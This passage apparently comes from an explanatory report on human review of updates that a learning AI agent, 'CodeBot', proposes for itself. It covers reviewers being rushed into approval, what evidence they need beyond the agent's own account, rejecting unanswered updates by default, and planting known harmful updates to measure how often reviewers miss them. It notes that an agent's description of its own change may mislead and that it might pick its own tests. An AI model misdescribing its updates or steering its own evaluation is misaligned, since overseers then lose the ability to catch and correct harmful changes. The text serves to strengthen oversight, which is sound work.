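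The developer also has a reason to approve updates quickly, because it may lose customers if a release is delayed. The company that He and colleagues studied measured success by the number of merged pull requests, and that number rose while reviewers commented on a smaller share of them. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer. For learning systems, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests regulators could watch a model's behaviour in real time. Outside auditors would need continuing access to the model's training data, updates and current weights, which is far more than developers give them for pre-release tests. A regulator with that access would face the same shortage of reviewers as the company.

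The person approving an update also needs more than the agent's description of it. For CodeBot's rule about restarting the payment service, the engineer should see:

- the exact wording, next to any existing rule that it replaces or contradicts
- the session that prompted it, so that the engineer can check whether CodeBot understood the failure
- the largest drop on any protected case as well as the average change
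- how CodeBot with the new rule compares with the last fully tested version, and how many updates it has accepted since then
- which copies will use the rule, and in what circumstances
- what a rollback could not undo, such as a customer's interrupted purchase

A reviewer judging a change to the weights has little to go on except the test results, so it matters a great deal that someone other than the learning system chose the tests and that the reviewer can ask for more.

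The reviewer must also be able to refuse an update. If an update takes effect when nobody responds within a day, a busy reviewer approves it by doing nothing. Rejecting unanswered updates by default is safer, though the system will then learn more slowly whenever reviewers fall behind.

A company can measure how often its reviewers approve harmful updates by occasionally adding known harmful updates to the review queue, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect. If reviewers approve 8 out of 20, their estimated false acceptance rate is 40%, although with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Repeating the test each month would show whether reviewers miss more harmful updates as their workload grows. If they do, the company could reduce the number of proposals each reviewer handles in a day.
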